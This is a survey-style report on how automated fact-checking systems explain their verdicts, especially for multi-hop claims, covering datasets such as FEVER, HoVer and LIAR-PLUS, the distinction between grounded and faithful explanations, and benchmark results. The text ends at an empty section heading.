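# Natural-language explanations in automated fact-checking: what multi-hop claims demand and how explanations are evaluated

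## What a fact-checking explanation is and what it can be judged on

Automated fact-checking uses software to compare a claim with written evidence and report whether the evidence supports it. Journalists at organisations such as PolitiFact do the same job by hand, and one claim can take them several hours or days. Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2021), in *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*, describe the automated version as a pipeline of four tasks. Claim detection picks out statements worth checking, evidence retrieval finds relevant passages, verdict prediction labels each claim, and justification production gives the reasons. *Show Me the Work* (2025), a study of what professional fact-checkers require from such tools, divides the process into essentially the same four tasks.

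Reasons matter because a label alone often fails to persuade. Journalists argue for their reading of the evidence, and Guo and colleagues point out that such arguments are even more necessary when the verdict comes from a model whose workings nobody can inspect. In this report, an *explanation*, which some papers call a justification, is free text that justifies a verdict to a reader.

### FEVER and the three verdicts

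Much of the research on checking claims against Wikipedia goes back to the *FEVER* dataset (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018). Annotators wrote short claims based on sentences in the introductions of popular Wikipedia pages and altered many of them, for instance by negating them or swapping one entity for another. Annotators who had not seen the source sentence then labelled each claim as supported, refuted or not enough information. For the first two labels, they also recorded the sentences that supported or refuted the claim. The dataset contains 185,445 labelled claims.

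The labels deliberately avoid "true" and "false" because Wikipedia is only one source among many, and a system that does not check its evidence can at most report whether the claim agrees with it. Annotators likewise had to judge each claim as if they were "given only the selected sentences", and decide whether those sentences gave strong reason to believe or disbelieve it. In one of the guideline's examples, a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer does not by itself refute the claim that she is Canadian, because people can hold two citizenships. Thorne and colleagues advised the label "not enough information" unless annotators found more explicit evidence.

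They also built a baseline system. One component ranked pages by word overlap with the claim and kept five, a second ranked the sentences on those pages in a similar way and kept five, and an entailment model (one that decides whether a text follows from, contradicts or is neutral to another) produced the verdict. The system labelled 50.91% of the test claims correctly, but only 31.87% when the scoring also required the right evidence for supported and refuted claims. Some of that gap comes from incomplete annotation. In a manual check of 961 errors, the system had found valid evidence that the annotators had missed in about a fifth of cases. The rest of the gap comes from correct verdicts based on the wrong passages.

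These accuracies are out of date. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), an agent running on a small open model, qwen3.5:9b, reached 80.0% on a FEVER sample. This result isn't directly comparable with the 2018 system's, because the agent worked with a store of evidence selected from the annotations, while the 2018 system had to search Wikipedia. However high its accuracy, a system can still give a correct label for bad reasons.

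### Highlights, free text and chains of thought

A FEVER system returns sentences along with its label, and one could call those sentences the explanation. Guo and colleagues consider this a rather weak baseline because a list of passages doesn't show how the system used them or what it assumed. For example, one FEVER claim states that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. To check it, the reader has to combine an evidence sentence that places the riots in Los Angeles County with another, from a different page, that gives the county's rank.

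Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, uses this same claim to compare three forms of explanation. The first, called a highlight or *rationale*, is a selection of words or sentences from the input, such as "Rodney", "California" and "USA", offered as the reason for a verdict. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, note that some authors avoid "rationale" because it suggests human-like intent, but the term implies no such intent here. The second form is free text, which may use words that appear nowhere in the claim or the evidence, so it can explain the link between the two pages.

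A chain of thought is the third form: step-by-step text that a language model writes before it gives its answer. Researchers introduced it mainly to make answers more accurate, and its use as an explanation came as a by-product. On the page it can look just like a free-text explanation written afterwards, so it helps to write down the order of events. Let $x$ be the claim together with its evidence, $y$ the verdict and $e$ the explanation. A system that gives its verdict first works like this:

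$$y \sim p(y \mid x), \qquad e \sim p(e \mid x, y)$$

A system that explains first, as with a chain of thought, works like this:

$$e \sim p(e \mid x), \qquad y \sim p(y \mid x, e)$$

The explanation can influence the verdict in the explanation-first system but not in the verdict-first system, where the verdict already exists when the explanation is written. Even in the explanation-first system, this influence is not guaranteed, and Sun warns that a coherent chain of thought may still rationalise an answer after the fact. *Automated Justification Production for Claim Veracity in Fact Checking* (2024), a survey of such systems, includes other designs, some in which one model produces the verdict and explanation together and some in which two components work independently. With independent components, the explanation can support a different verdict from the one on the label.

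### A claim that takes three passages

*EX-FEVER* (2023) is a dataset of more than 60,000 claims with human-written explanations, in which each claim draws on two or three linked Wikipedia articles. One of its claims is that John Mayer is an American singer-songwriter and that an American record label owned by Sony Music Entertainment later re-released his debut EP (a record shorter than an album). The claim doesn't name the EP or the label, so a checker has to go from the article on Mayer to the EP, *Inside Wants Out*, then to Columbia Records, and then to the label's owner.

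Each of these steps is a *hop*, a step of reasoning that draws on one further passage. A *multi-hop claim* is one that nobody can judge without combining two or more passages. *Inside Wants Out* and Columbia Records are the *bridge entities* that link one passage to the next.

The gold explanation (gold meaning that human annotators supplied it and researchers treat it as correct) has one sentence for each article. In paraphrase:

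- John Mayer is an American singer-songwriter whose first EP was *Inside Wants Out*.
- *Inside Wants Out*, Mayer's debut EP, later came out again on Columbia Records.
- Columbia Records is an American label that Sony Music Entertainment owns.

The verdict is "supported". Explanations for other verdicts must do more. If the claim had named Universal instead of Sony, the explanation would need to identify that word as the error and give the real owner. If the article on Columbia Records had been missing, the explanation would need to state that the evidence doesn't establish who owns the label. Kotonya and Toni (2020) observe in *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking* that this last case is particularly difficult for machines, because most systems build explanations from their input, which doesn't contain the missing fact.

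The example also shows the difference between an *extractive* explanation, which copies pieces of the input, and an *abstractive* one, which consists of new sentences. The Wikipedia article on the EP has a sentence saying that "the album was later re-released by Columbia Records" on 2 August 2002, without one of its tracks. Copied alone, the sentence doesn't tell the reader which album it means, and it includes a date and a track list that are irrelevant to the claim. *EX-FEVER* favours rewriting for these reasons. However, a new sentence can misreport its source, while a copied one can only mislead out of context. Abstractive systems were rare in 2020. Kotonya and Toni listed ten fact-checking systems with an explanation component, and only their own went beyond extraction to write new summary text.

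### What can be right or wrong with an explanation

Suppose a system labels the Mayer claim "supported" and gives an explanation. A reader who asks whether the explanation is good might be asking about several different things, as small, invented changes to the gold text show.

An explanation is *grounded* if the evidence supports every statement in it. If the explanation added that Columbia re-released the EP because the first pressing had sold out, a detail invented for this example, it would no longer be grounded, though the three original sentences would still support the verdict. This would be so even if the detail were true, because grounding depends only on what the evidence passages support. *Can LLMs Produce Faithful Explanations For Fact-checking?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of grounding error. An extrinsic error, such as the sold-out pressing, adds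 information that is not in the source. An intrinsic error misrepresents information that is in the source, for example by crediting the re-release to Mayer Music, the label that released the original in 1999.

Now go back to the gold text and delete the last sentence. Everything left is grounded, but the explanation is no longer *sufficient*: it lacks a fact needed to reach the verdict, namely that Sony owns Columbia. Many readers will not notice, because they know who owns Columbia and fill the gap without thinking. The FEVER guideline about "only the selected sentences" exists to stop exactly this, and even trained annotators slipped. When Thorne and colleagues checked 227 annotated claims themselves, only 4 had the wrong label, and most of the faulty ones had the right label with evidence that did not suffice. (The literature on highlights uses "sufficient" in a second way, for a selection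 from which the *model* can still make its prediction. Here the word refers to the facts, whatever the model does with them.)

An explanation can also include too much. If the gold explanation were kept whole and a sentence were added saying that the reissue dropped one track, the text would still be grounded and sufficient, but it wouldn't be *minimal*. An explanation is minimal if removing any part would make it insufficient. Kotonya and Toni include a similar property, parsimony, among those they want from a fact-checking explanation. Minimality is a strict standard. *EX-FEVER* describes its gold explanations as "minimally sufficient", yet the first two sentences of the one for the Mayer claim both say that *Inside Wants Out* was his first EP. A human editor would probably leave the repetition in, because it makes the chain easier to follow.

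An explanation is *plausible* if it looks convincing to a human reader. The three properties so far concern the text and the evidence, and plausibility doesn't guarantee any of them. For example, an explanation could say that Mayer's first EP was *Room for Squares*, that Columbia Records later re-released it, and that Sony owns Columbia. This reads as smoothly as the gold text and names a real record and the right label, but *Room for Squares* is Mayer's first full-length album, from 2001. Someone who doesn't know his discography has no reason to doubt the explanation, especially when the verdict beside it is correct.

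*Faithful* is the hardest of these words, partly because the literature uses it in two senses. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes both. In research on text generation, output is faithful if the input supports it, while in research on explaining models, an explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning behind the model's prediction. Fact-checking papers use both senses. Kim and colleagues define faithfulness in a footnote as factual consistency between explanation and evidence. They report that human raters found 30% of the explanations from their best method faithful, which measures consistency with the evidence and not whether the explanations reflect the model's reasoning. Here, "faithful" means only that an explanation is true to the model's reasoning, and "grounded" means that it is true to the evidence.

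The explanation in the Mayer example can become unfaithful without any change to its wording. Dataset builders have known for years that models learn a false link between words like "not" and the verdict "refuted", and *EX-FEVER* told its annotators to use negation sparingly for this reason. Suppose a model labels the Mayer claim "supported" only because it contains no negation, then prints the gold explanation word for word. The text is grounded, sufficient and plausible, but it is unfaithful because its three facts played no part in the verdict. A faithful explanation would say that the claim contains no negation, which would not justify any conclusion about John Mayer.

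Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) gave the distinction between faithful and plausible explanations its standard form in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. They point out that a separate text generator trained on human-written explanations learns what people find convincing, with no guarantee that its output matches what the predicting model did. Human ratings can't establish faithfulness either, because people who understood the model well enough to judge it wouldn't need the explanation. Their ratings measure plausibility instead. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, because every explanation simplifies and is certain to differ from the model somewhere.

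*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives an example of why faithfulness cannot be judged from the output alone. A model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a document that contains this fact. It may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have learned the answer in training and then found a document that agreed. The answer and citation are identical either way, so a test of faithfulness needs some access to the process that produced them. Researchers have proposed many such tests since 2020, but Sun still describes faithfulness in 2026 as an open validation problem, because the proposed measures rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can differ across tasks and models.

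Finally, an explanation is *useful* if it helps the reader judge the verdict, which means accepting right verdicts and catching wrong ones. The gold text could be replaced with "The claim is correct, because the evidence confirms that a Sony-owned label re-released John Mayer's debut EP." This version stays within the evidence and sounds reasonable. It even passes a mechanical version of the sufficiency test, since any claim follows from itself. But it names neither the record nor the label, so the reader has nothing to look up. It states the verdict without giving the reasons for it, a fault known as *label leakage*.

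A useful explanation isn't necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with these highlights than without them, because sensible-looking highlights would appear with correct answers. But the highlights would always be wrong about which words the model had relied on.

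## Why claims that need several passages are harder to explain

More than 87% of the claims in FEVER need information from only one Wikipedia article, according to *HoVer* (Jiang, Bordia and colleagues, 2020). An explanation of such a claim can stay close to the wording of the evidence. A multi-hop claim needs more than one sentence of evidence, and annotators often deliberately removed from the claim the name that would lead a reader from one article to the next.

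### How annotators add a hop

Jiang and colleagues started from HotpotQA, a collection of questions that each need two Wikipedia articles to answer. Crowd workers turned each question and its answer into a claim. One claim, paraphrased, was that Patrick Carpentier competes in the NASCAR Sprint Cup Series in a Ford Fusion, a car introduced for the 2006 model year.

To add a hop, the researchers picked an entity in the claim, here Carpentier, and searched for other articles that link to his page. A worker chose the article on the 1997 season of CART, another racing series, and replaced Carpentier's name with "the Rookie of The Year in the 1997 CART season". Workers had to remove the original name. The claim is still about the same man and car, but a checker now needs three articles, and Carpentier has become a bridge entity. *HoVer* repeats this step to reach four articles. The annotators of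 *EX-FEVER* made much the same substitution, using descriptions from hyperlinked pages.

Jiang and colleagues draw each claim as a graph in which every article is a node and every edge is a hyperlink or a comparison. The fourth article can attach to any of the other three. In one version of the Carpentier claim, a worker described the 1997 CART season as the one that ended with the 1997 Marlboro 500. The four articles then form a line, so a checker has to identify the season before looking for its best rookie, and an explanation has to follow the same order. In another version, a worker kept the season as it was and described NASCAR as the group that held an event at the Saugus Speedway. That graph is a star with Carpentier's article at the centre. A checker can work out the two descriptions in either order, so an explanation has more freedom in how it orders the steps.

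### What the explanation has to contain

Like the John Mayer claim, the three-hop claim needs an explanation with one fact for each article: Carpentier was Rookie of the Year in the 1997 CART season, Carpentier drove a Ford Fusion in the NASCAR Sprint Cup Series, and the Ford Fusion dates from the 2006 model year. The repeated name connects the facts. Without it, a reader couldn't tell that the rookie and the NASCAR driver are the same person.

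For other verdicts, the explanation has to identify the hop that fails or the link that is missing, and it can be hard to tell which of the two has happened. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a claim that Christian Bale starred in a 2010 film by an American director. The evidence is that the English director Christopher Nolan made *The Dark Knight* in 2010. (The film came out in 2008, but this doesn't affect the point.) Although "English" contradicts "American", the right label is "not enough information" rather than "refuted", because Bale could have made another film that year with an American director.

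Trained annotators could not consistently distinguish "refuted" claims from those with "not enough information". When Jiang and colleagues had another annotator label a sample of 100 claims, only 63% of the labels matched the majority vote. They therefore merged the two labels into "not supported", and agreement rose to 90%. This made sense for a dataset mainly about finding evidence, but the merged label doesn't show whether an explanation should point out a false detail or name a missing link.

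### Scores by number of hops

*HoVer* contains just over 26,000 claims. Claims with more hops are longer, averaging 19 tokens (words or pieces of words) at two hops, 24 at three and 32 at four, compared with about 9 in FEVER. The 2020 baseline system found articles with a word-matching search and used BERT, a small language model from 2018, to choose evidence and decide the verdict.

Later papers also report results by number of hops. In *ReflectFact*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models the gold evidence and measured macro-F1, which averages the scores for each label so that both count equally. In *Grounding Multi-Hop Reasoning in Structural Causal Models via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the small open model Qwen3-8B to lay out its evidence and intermediate conclusions as a graph.

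| Result on *HoVer* (%) | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims with every gold article in the top 100 search results, 2020 | 80.0 | 39.2 | 15.6 |
| Accuracy of BERT from the claim alone | 57.5 | 67.7 | 63.6 |
| Accuracy of BERT with gold evidence | 79.8 | 83.5 | 78.6 |
| Accuracy of people with gold evidence | 92.6 | 88.4 | 87.2 |
| Macro-F1 of GPT-4o-mini with gold evidence, from Zhao and colleagues | 76.7 | 73.1 | 68.9 |
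| Macro-F1 of ReflectFact with gold evidence | 83.3 | 76.9 | 73.7 |
| Accuracy of the model from Bu and colleagues | 73.4 | 63.2 | 60.9 |

The search results drop sharply as hops increase, but BERT's verdicts do not get steadily worse when it has the right evidence, and it did best on three-hop claims. This is partly because BERT could guess many three-hop labels from the wording of the claim alone, as the row above shows. Compared with that row, the evidence added about 22 points at two hops and only 15 or 16 at three and four. The newer models do decline steadily. Zhao and colleagues supplied the gold evidence, so failed searches can't explain the decline in their two rows. None of these models is near the current frontier, and the change from left to right is more informative than any single score.

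Some of the remaining errors are in the labels. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) looked for bad examples in several fact-verification benchmarks, including *HoVer*. Of the cases that annotators reviewed, 159 were ambiguous, 117 had the wrong label, and 68 were mistakes by a model.

When the whole 2020 system was run, including search, its best verdict accuracy was 73.7%. But for only 14.5% of claims did it both give the right label and find at least one gold sentence from every article. About four in five of its correct verdicts therefore came without the full evidence, so an explanation that used only what the system had found would usually have been incomplete. People scored 88% and 81% on the same two measures, on a sample of 100 claims.

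### How errors compound

Suppose a system gets each hop right with probability $p$, and its mistakes on different hops are independent. The chance that a chain of $n$ hops is right from end to end is

$$P(\text{all right}) = p^{\,n}$$

If a system gets each hop right with probability $p = 0.9$, and errors are independent, it gets every hop right in about 73% of three-hop chains ($0.9^3 = 0.729$) and about 66% of four-hop chains. A system that seems reliable at each step therefore makes at least one error in more than a quarter of three-hop chains.

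Independence is a strong assumption. If all the mistakes fall on the same difficult claims, 90% of the chains are right. If no claim ever has more than one mistake, the figure is 70%. The estimate of 73% is thus close to the worst case for three hops at 90% each. A formula that holds in every case is

$$P(\text{all right}) = P(h_1)\,P(h_2 \mid h_1)\,P(h_3 \mid h_1, h_2)$$

where $h_i$ means that hop $i$ is right. The condition matters because a wrong bridge entity usually ruins everything after it. A system that has settled on the wrong driver will look up the wrong car, however well it reads. If 90% is the success rate at each hop when the earlier hops have gone well, the answer is exactly 73% and there is no need to assume independence.

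Giving every hop the same $p$ is also unrealistic, as the search results in the table show. The search found both articles for 80.0% of two-hop claims, which implies a success rate of about 89% per article if each is found independently. At that rate, it should have found all the articles for about 72% of three-hop claims and 64% of four-hop claims. It actually found them for 39.2% and 15.6%, which implies about 73% and 63% per article. Longer chains need more articles, and these are harder to find because each substitution removes a name that the search could have matched. *Breaking the Static Graph* (2026), which tests a retrieval system on *HoVer*, describes such chains as fragile because one missed step is enough to lose the whole chain.

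Verdict accuracy doesn't reveal much of this. If the system with 73% of its chains intact guesses at random between two labels whenever a chain breaks, it will be right on about another 13.5% of claims, for a total of about 86%. The explanations for those extra correct verdicts will still contain an error. Refuted claims are easier, since a system needs only the false hop and any bridges that lead to it. A system may also recover from a mistake by noticing that a page doesn't fit or by finding another route to the same fact.

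Finally, a system can write more steps than the claim has hops. Six steps that are each 95% accurate give about 74% accuracy overall, hardly better than three steps at 90%. Bu and colleagues found that accuracy on *EX-FEVER* rose with the length of the reasoning chain and then fell. Length may not have caused the fall, because a model may write more when a claim is hard. But they also compared prompts on the same claims, and prompting Qwen3-14B to write out the graph, with no extra training, cut its accuracy on two-hop *HoVer* claims from 57.5% to 47.2%. The smaller Qwen3-8B's accuracy hardly changed on two-hop claims but fell by about ten points on three-hop claims.

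### Multi-hop claims outside Wikipedia benchmarks

Some multi-hop claims are written for datasets and use descriptions few people would, such as "the Rookie of The Year in the 1997 CART season" for a racing driver, but real political claims can also need several pieces of evidence. *Multi-Hop Fact Checking of Political Claims* (Ostrowski, Arora and colleagues, 2020) introduced PolitiHop, a dataset built from 500 claims that PolitiFact had checked. Annotators read the journalist's article on each claim and marked sets of sentences that would be enough to decide it. Only 24.8% of the claims needed just one sentence, compared with 83.2% in FEVER. However, "hop" has a looser meaning here, a step between sentences of one article rather than to another Wikipedia page, and the journalist has already done the searching.

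Ostrowski and colleagues also tested whether a model could learn this kind of reasoning from other datasets. They compared different ways of training Transformer-XH, which passes information between sentences, before its final training on PolitiHop. Starting with LIAR-PLUS, a larger set of PolitiFact claims, raised its macro-F1 on test verdicts from 43.3 to 57.3. Training on FEVER before LIAR-PLUS didn't help overall. Macro-F1 on verdicts rose slightly on the test set, to 59.9, but fell from 64.6 to 48.6 on the development set, and the share of test claims with both the right verdict and a complete evidence set fell from 24.5% to 21.5%.

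The PolitiHop paper suggests that FEVER may transfer poorly because Wikipedia and PolitiFact are too different. By a standard measure of divergence, FEVER was about four times as far from PolitiHop as LIAR-PLUS was. FEVER claims also mostly need only one sentence of evidence, so a model could learn little multi-hop skill from them, and the result doesn't show that such skills fail to transfer. The evidence is also thin, because each result comes from a single training run and 149 of the 200 test claims are false.

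Language models now write many of the statements that need checking. In *FactCG*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) counted the hops in sentences that language models had written from source documents when summarising news, describing data in prose or answering questions. GPT-4o extracted the facts in each document as triples, each consisting of two entities and a relation between them, and then picked out the triples that a sentence relied on. The number of hops was the size of the largest connected group of these triples.

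About 57% of the sentences from the summaries and data descriptions needed two or more hops, as did 49% of those from the question answering. In a synthetic dataset that developers use to train fact-checking models, only 29% did, so models are trained on easier material than they will have to check. The exact percentages depend on how finely GPT-4o divides a document into triples, as Lei and colleagues acknowledge. They also left out sentences that the document didn't support, because such a sentence may have no chain to count. And since all the hops lie within one document, the figures don't show how often a checker would have to search for another page.

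### Wrong bridges and vanishing details

A chain can go wrong at the bridge entity even when every sentence in the explanation is supported by some page. *R2VC* (2026), which describes a modular fact-checking system, lists fetching passages about a different entity with a similar name as the most common retrieval failure. This could happen with the Ford Fusion, because Ford sold an unrelated small car under the same name in Europe from 2002. A system that retrieved the page for that car could write that the claim is false because the Fusion was already on sale years before 2006. The explanation would name a bridge entity and give a real date, but for the wrong car. A reader can catch this error only if the explanation identifies the entity precisely, and a name alone isn't always enough.

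Systems can also find the right entity and then lose part of the claim. Many first replace each description with the name it stands for, because a claim with names in it is easier to check. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a claim that mentions "a 2017 American black comedy crime film". The film is *War Dogs*, which came out in 2016, so the claim has the wrong year. Replacing the description with the title removes that error, and later components may then check every remaining detail correctly and return "supported".

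A little logic shows what has gone missing. Let $D_1(x)$ mean that $x$ is an American black comedy crime film, $D_2(x)$ that $x$ came out in 2017, and $P(x)$ whatever else the claim states about it. The original claim is

$$\exists x\,[\,D_1(x) \wedge D_2(x) \wedge P(x)\,]$$

Replacing the description with the title $w$ reduces the claim to $P(w)$. This is safe only if the system separately checks $D_1(w)$ and $D_2(w)$. An explanation can show this check by stating that the film is *War Dogs* and that it dates from 2016, not 2017.

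The same formula accounts for the Christian Bale example, where Nolan's film fails one condition but some other film might meet them all. A false detail refutes a claim only if the rest of the claim identifies a single entity. The wrong year refutes the claim if $P$ is true of *War Dogs* alone, but if $P$ could be true of another film, the evidence doesn't settle whether the claim is true. An explanation of a "refuted" verdict should therefore show why no other candidate fits.

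### Shortcuts by word matching

Some claims that look multi-hop can be checked without following the chain. If a claim shares distinctive words with every gold article, a search can find each article separately, without using one to reach the next. Jiang and colleagues set out to prevent this. They think an ideal multi-hop claim has at least one supporting article that a search can't reliably find by matching against the claim alone. Their search results suggest that the substitutions made word matching much less effective.

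Models can take a similar shortcut when they decide the verdict, by treating evidence that shares many words with the claim as conclusive. Ostrowski and colleagues looked for this in PolitiHop by comparing claims whose irrelevant sentences shared few names with the evidence to claims whose irrelevant sentences shared many. BERT's macro-F1 on verdicts dropped from 62.0 with few shared names to 47.5 with many. Transformer-XH, which can combine information from several sentences, showed no drop, though the comparison used a small development set.

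This shortcut is especially harmful when a hop is missing, because the remaining evidence still looks relevant. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, trained models to recognise "not enough information" from examples with a placeholder in place of evidence. The models scored a perfect 1.0 on new placeholder examples, but a model trained this way scored 0 on *HoVer* claims with one required fact removed. In the main experiments, which used scientific claims with related but insufficient evidence, the most common error was to answer "supported". A system that makes this error has not detected the gap, so it can't explain which link is missing.

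The training examples seem to be the cause. Qwen2.5-7B, a small general-purpose model, recognised 96% of the hard scientific cases before any special training, partly because it answered "not enough information" too often. After training on placeholders, it recognised about 1%. Training on a mixture that included related but insufficient evidence brought the figure back to 86%, and the model no longer overused the label. Models that do well on benchmarks still have related weaknesses. Lei and colleagues found that roughly half of their models' correct "supported" verdicts did not change when a sentence the claim needed was deleted.

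### Several valid chains for one claim

Real claims often have more than one right chain of evidence. One claim in the PolitiHop dataset is that 20 million Chinese people converted to Islam after it turned out that the coronavirus doesn't affect Muslims. The PolitiFact article gives two reasons to reject it. The video offered as proof was online months before the outbreak, and Muslims can catch the virus, as the spread of COVID-19 in Iran showed. Either reason is enough to reject the claim as stated, and the dataset records two evidence sets for it.

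This is common in PolitiHop. Articles read by one annotator had an average of 2.44 sufficient sets, compared with 4.08 for articles read by two, whose sets Ostrowski and colleagues pooled. Each annotator seems to have found much that the other missed, since pooling identical sets would have added nothing. However, the two averages come from different articles, and some sets may differ by only a sentence. Agreement on individual sentences was also low, at 0.437 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.638 for the verdicts. A third annotator might well have found more sets.

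Each claim in *HoVer* comes with the chain its annotators used to build it, but other chains may exist. If Carpentier's own article mentioned his 1997 award, a checker could skip the article on the CART season and judge the three-hop claim from two pages. Jiang and colleagues reduced this risk by excluding new articles whose titles already appeared in the text of the existing ones, but an article can mention a fact without using the title of the page it came from. People who picked out evidence for a sample of *HoVer* claims matched the gold sentences exactly for only 42.1% of four-hop claims. Their overlap with the gold sentences was still high, with an F1 of 87.3, so many of the mismatches probably involved a sentence or two rather than a completely different chain.

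Scoring rules treat such cases differently. Ostrowski and colleagues give credit for the right verdict with any one complete evidence set. This is fair to a system that chooses a different set from the one an annotator preferred, but it works only for sets that someone has recorded. The *HoVer* score requires a gold sentence from every article in the original chain, so a system that judged the Carpentier claim correctly from two pages would fail, even if its explanation contained every fact needed for the verdict.

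## Human-written explanations and the systems trained to imitate them

Most systems that write explanations learned from thousands of examples supplied by people. In their 2020 survey, Kotonya and Toni doubted that crowd workers could write these examples, because a competent fact-checking explanation takes some expertise. They pointed instead to fact-checking websites, where journalists had already published the reasons for their verdicts. The earliest datasets came from such sites, so their gold explanations are texts written for another purpose.

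### Explanations taken from journalists

In 2018, Alhindi and colleagues released LIAR-PLUS, a dataset of 12,836 statements that PolitiFact had checked. Most PolitiFact articles end with a short, clearly marked summary of the reasons for the ruling, so a script could extract it as the gold explanation. Alhindi and colleagues also deleted any sentence with words identical or similar to the label, so that a model could not get the verdict directly from the explanation.

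*Explainable Automated Fact-Checking for Public Health Claims* (Kotonya and Toni, 2020) presents the second large collection, PUBHEALTH. It has 11,832 claims from five fact-checking sites, two news agencies and Health News Review, which judged the reliability of health stories. The text used as the explanation depends on the source. For Snopes, it is the passage on what is true and what is false, or the concluding paragraph. For Associated Press and Reuters, the claim is a headline and the explanation is the article's leading paragraph. These claims are always labelled "true" because Kotonya and Toni assumed that reputable agencies had verified their headlines.

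The two agencies account for 4,103 claims, over a third of the dataset and two thirds of the claims labelled true. One of the true claims is "Families tell U.S. lawmakers of heparin deaths". In its explanation, a man who said he had lost his wife and a son to tainted heparin urged lawmakers to protect other patients. The explanation adds detail to the headline but no separate reason to believe it.

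The labels for the 2,403 claims from Health News Review appear to come from star ratings, with zero to two stars converted to "false". This creates a different problem, because a low rating means the news story was poor, and a poor story can still report something true.

Kotonya and Toni acknowledge that they did not control for the intended purpose of the texts used as explanations in PUBHEALTH. *Tell Me Why* (2024), which uses the dataset to study explanations from large language models, describes these texts as gold explanations by journalists. Even texts written by fact-checkers can explain little. One false claim is that Obamacare requires patients aged 76 and over to be admitted to hospital by a primary care physician in order to be covered by Medicare. The gold explanation is the same sentence with "does not require" in place of "requires", which is label leakage in text that models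 are supposed to imitate.

### Explanations written for a dataset

The FEVER dataset did not include explanations. *Generating Zero-shot Abstractive Explanations for Rumour Verification* (2024) recounts that Stammbach and Ash added some in 2020 by giving GPT-3 a few examples and having it write the rest. The resulting dataset, e-FEVER, is easy to produce, but *EX-FEVER* notes that nobody can guarantee the quality of such text. A model trained on e-FEVER learns to imitate GPT-3's writing, including its errors.

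*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) returns to human-written explanations, but the people who wrote them had not seen the fact-checking articles. Its 4,568 claims come from 50 fact-checking organisations. For each claim, one annotator read the article and rebuilt its reasoning as questions and answers, about 2.6 per claim, with answers drawn from web pages published before the claim. A second annotator read only the claim and these questions and answers, then chose a verdict and wrote a justification. When the two annotators' verdicts differed, as they did for about a quarter of the claims, new annotators repeated the work. If the verdicts still differed, Schlichtkrull and colleagues discarded the claim.

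This procedure checks whether the evidence is sufficient while it collects the explanations, because an annotator who is missing a fact will often reach a different verdict. The procedure does not ensure that the explanations are strictly grounded in the evidence. Suppose a claim says that half of a group had been vaccinated by 1 February, and the evidence gives 33% for 31 January. Schlichtkrull and colleagues let the annotator argue that a jump to 50% in one day is unlikely, although no source says so. Human fact-checkers routinely reason this way, and a strict test of grounding would penalise them for it.

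AVeriTeC is still used, though often only for its verdicts. *ClaimCheck* (2025), for example, compares systems by verdict accuracy, listing HerO at 75.2% on the development set.

### Choosing sentences and a verdict together

LIAR-PLUS made it possible to train a system to explain. *Generating Fact Checking Explanations* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) treated explanation as summarisation. The input was the claim and the body of the PolitiFact article, which averaged 904 words in 39 sentences. The target was the journalist's closing summary, which averaged 89 words in four sentences.

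Atanasova and colleagues' system could only copy sentences, so its training data needed labels for which ones to copy. They labelled the four sentences in each article that overlapped most with the gold summary, as measured by ROUGE, a family of scores for shared words and phrases. They then trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to score every sentence, and used the four highest-scoring sentences as the explanation. A second component, also built on DistilBERT, chose among PolitiFact's six verdicts, which range from "true" to "pants on fire".

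They trained these components separately and also as a joint model, in which the two tasks share some internal layers. Training the joint model minimises a weighted sum of two errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \gamma\, H(p_E, y_E) + \eta\, H(p_F, y_F)$$

Here $p_E$ and $p_F$ are the model's predictions for the sentences and the verdict, $y_E$ and $y_F$ are the correct answers, and $H$ is cross-entropy, which grows as the model assigns less probability to the correct answer. The best weights were $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.1$, which brought the two errors to roughly the same scale.

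Joint training raised macro-F1 on verdicts from 0.313 to 0.323. This is a small gain on a hard task, since even a model given the gold summary reached only 0.443. The explanations matched the gold text slightly less closely. Their ROUGE-1 score, which measures single-word overlap, was 35.1, compared with 35.7 for the model trained only to explain and 28.1 for copying the article's first four sentences.

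Human raters still mostly preferred the joint model's explanations to those of the explanation-only model. Three annotators ranked the gold summary and both systems' explanations for 40 claims, with 1 as the best rank. For overall quality, the average rank was 1.58 for the gold summary, 1.90 for the joint model and 2.03 for the explanation-only model. The joint model's lead over the explanation-only model was larger on coverage of the important points, at 1.68 to 1.89. But one annotator preferred the explanation-only model overall, and agreement between annotators was low, at 0.32 for overall quality and 0.26 for coverage on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

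In a second test, annotators read an explanation and judged whether the claim was true or false, or said they couldn't tell. Two annotators agreed on the correct answer for 40.3% of the gold summaries, 30.0% of the joint model's explanations and 23.7% of the explanation-only model's. The difference between the two systems seems to be five explanations out of 80. Both tests favour joint training, but neither is enough to say confidently how much it helps.

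One example suggests why the raters' judgments differed from the ROUGE scores. The claim was that over half of 1.3 million temporary mortgage modifications had defaulted. The journalist's summary opens with an irrelevant remark about how Marco Rubio fared on his numbers in the last full week of a Senate race. The explanation-only model selected sentences that resemble this summary and mostly repeat what Rubio said. The joint model selected the sentence reporting that 699,924 trial modifications had been cancelled, slightly more than half. A reader could use the joint model's explanation but not the other, even though it got the lower ROUGE score.

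Both models took as input an article in which a journalist had already found and weighed the evidence, so the method can't explain a claim that nobody has yet investigated. Joint training also doesn't make the explanation faithful, because the verdict component uses the whole article and isn't constrained to rely on the four sentences shown to the reader.

### Turning extracted sentences into prose

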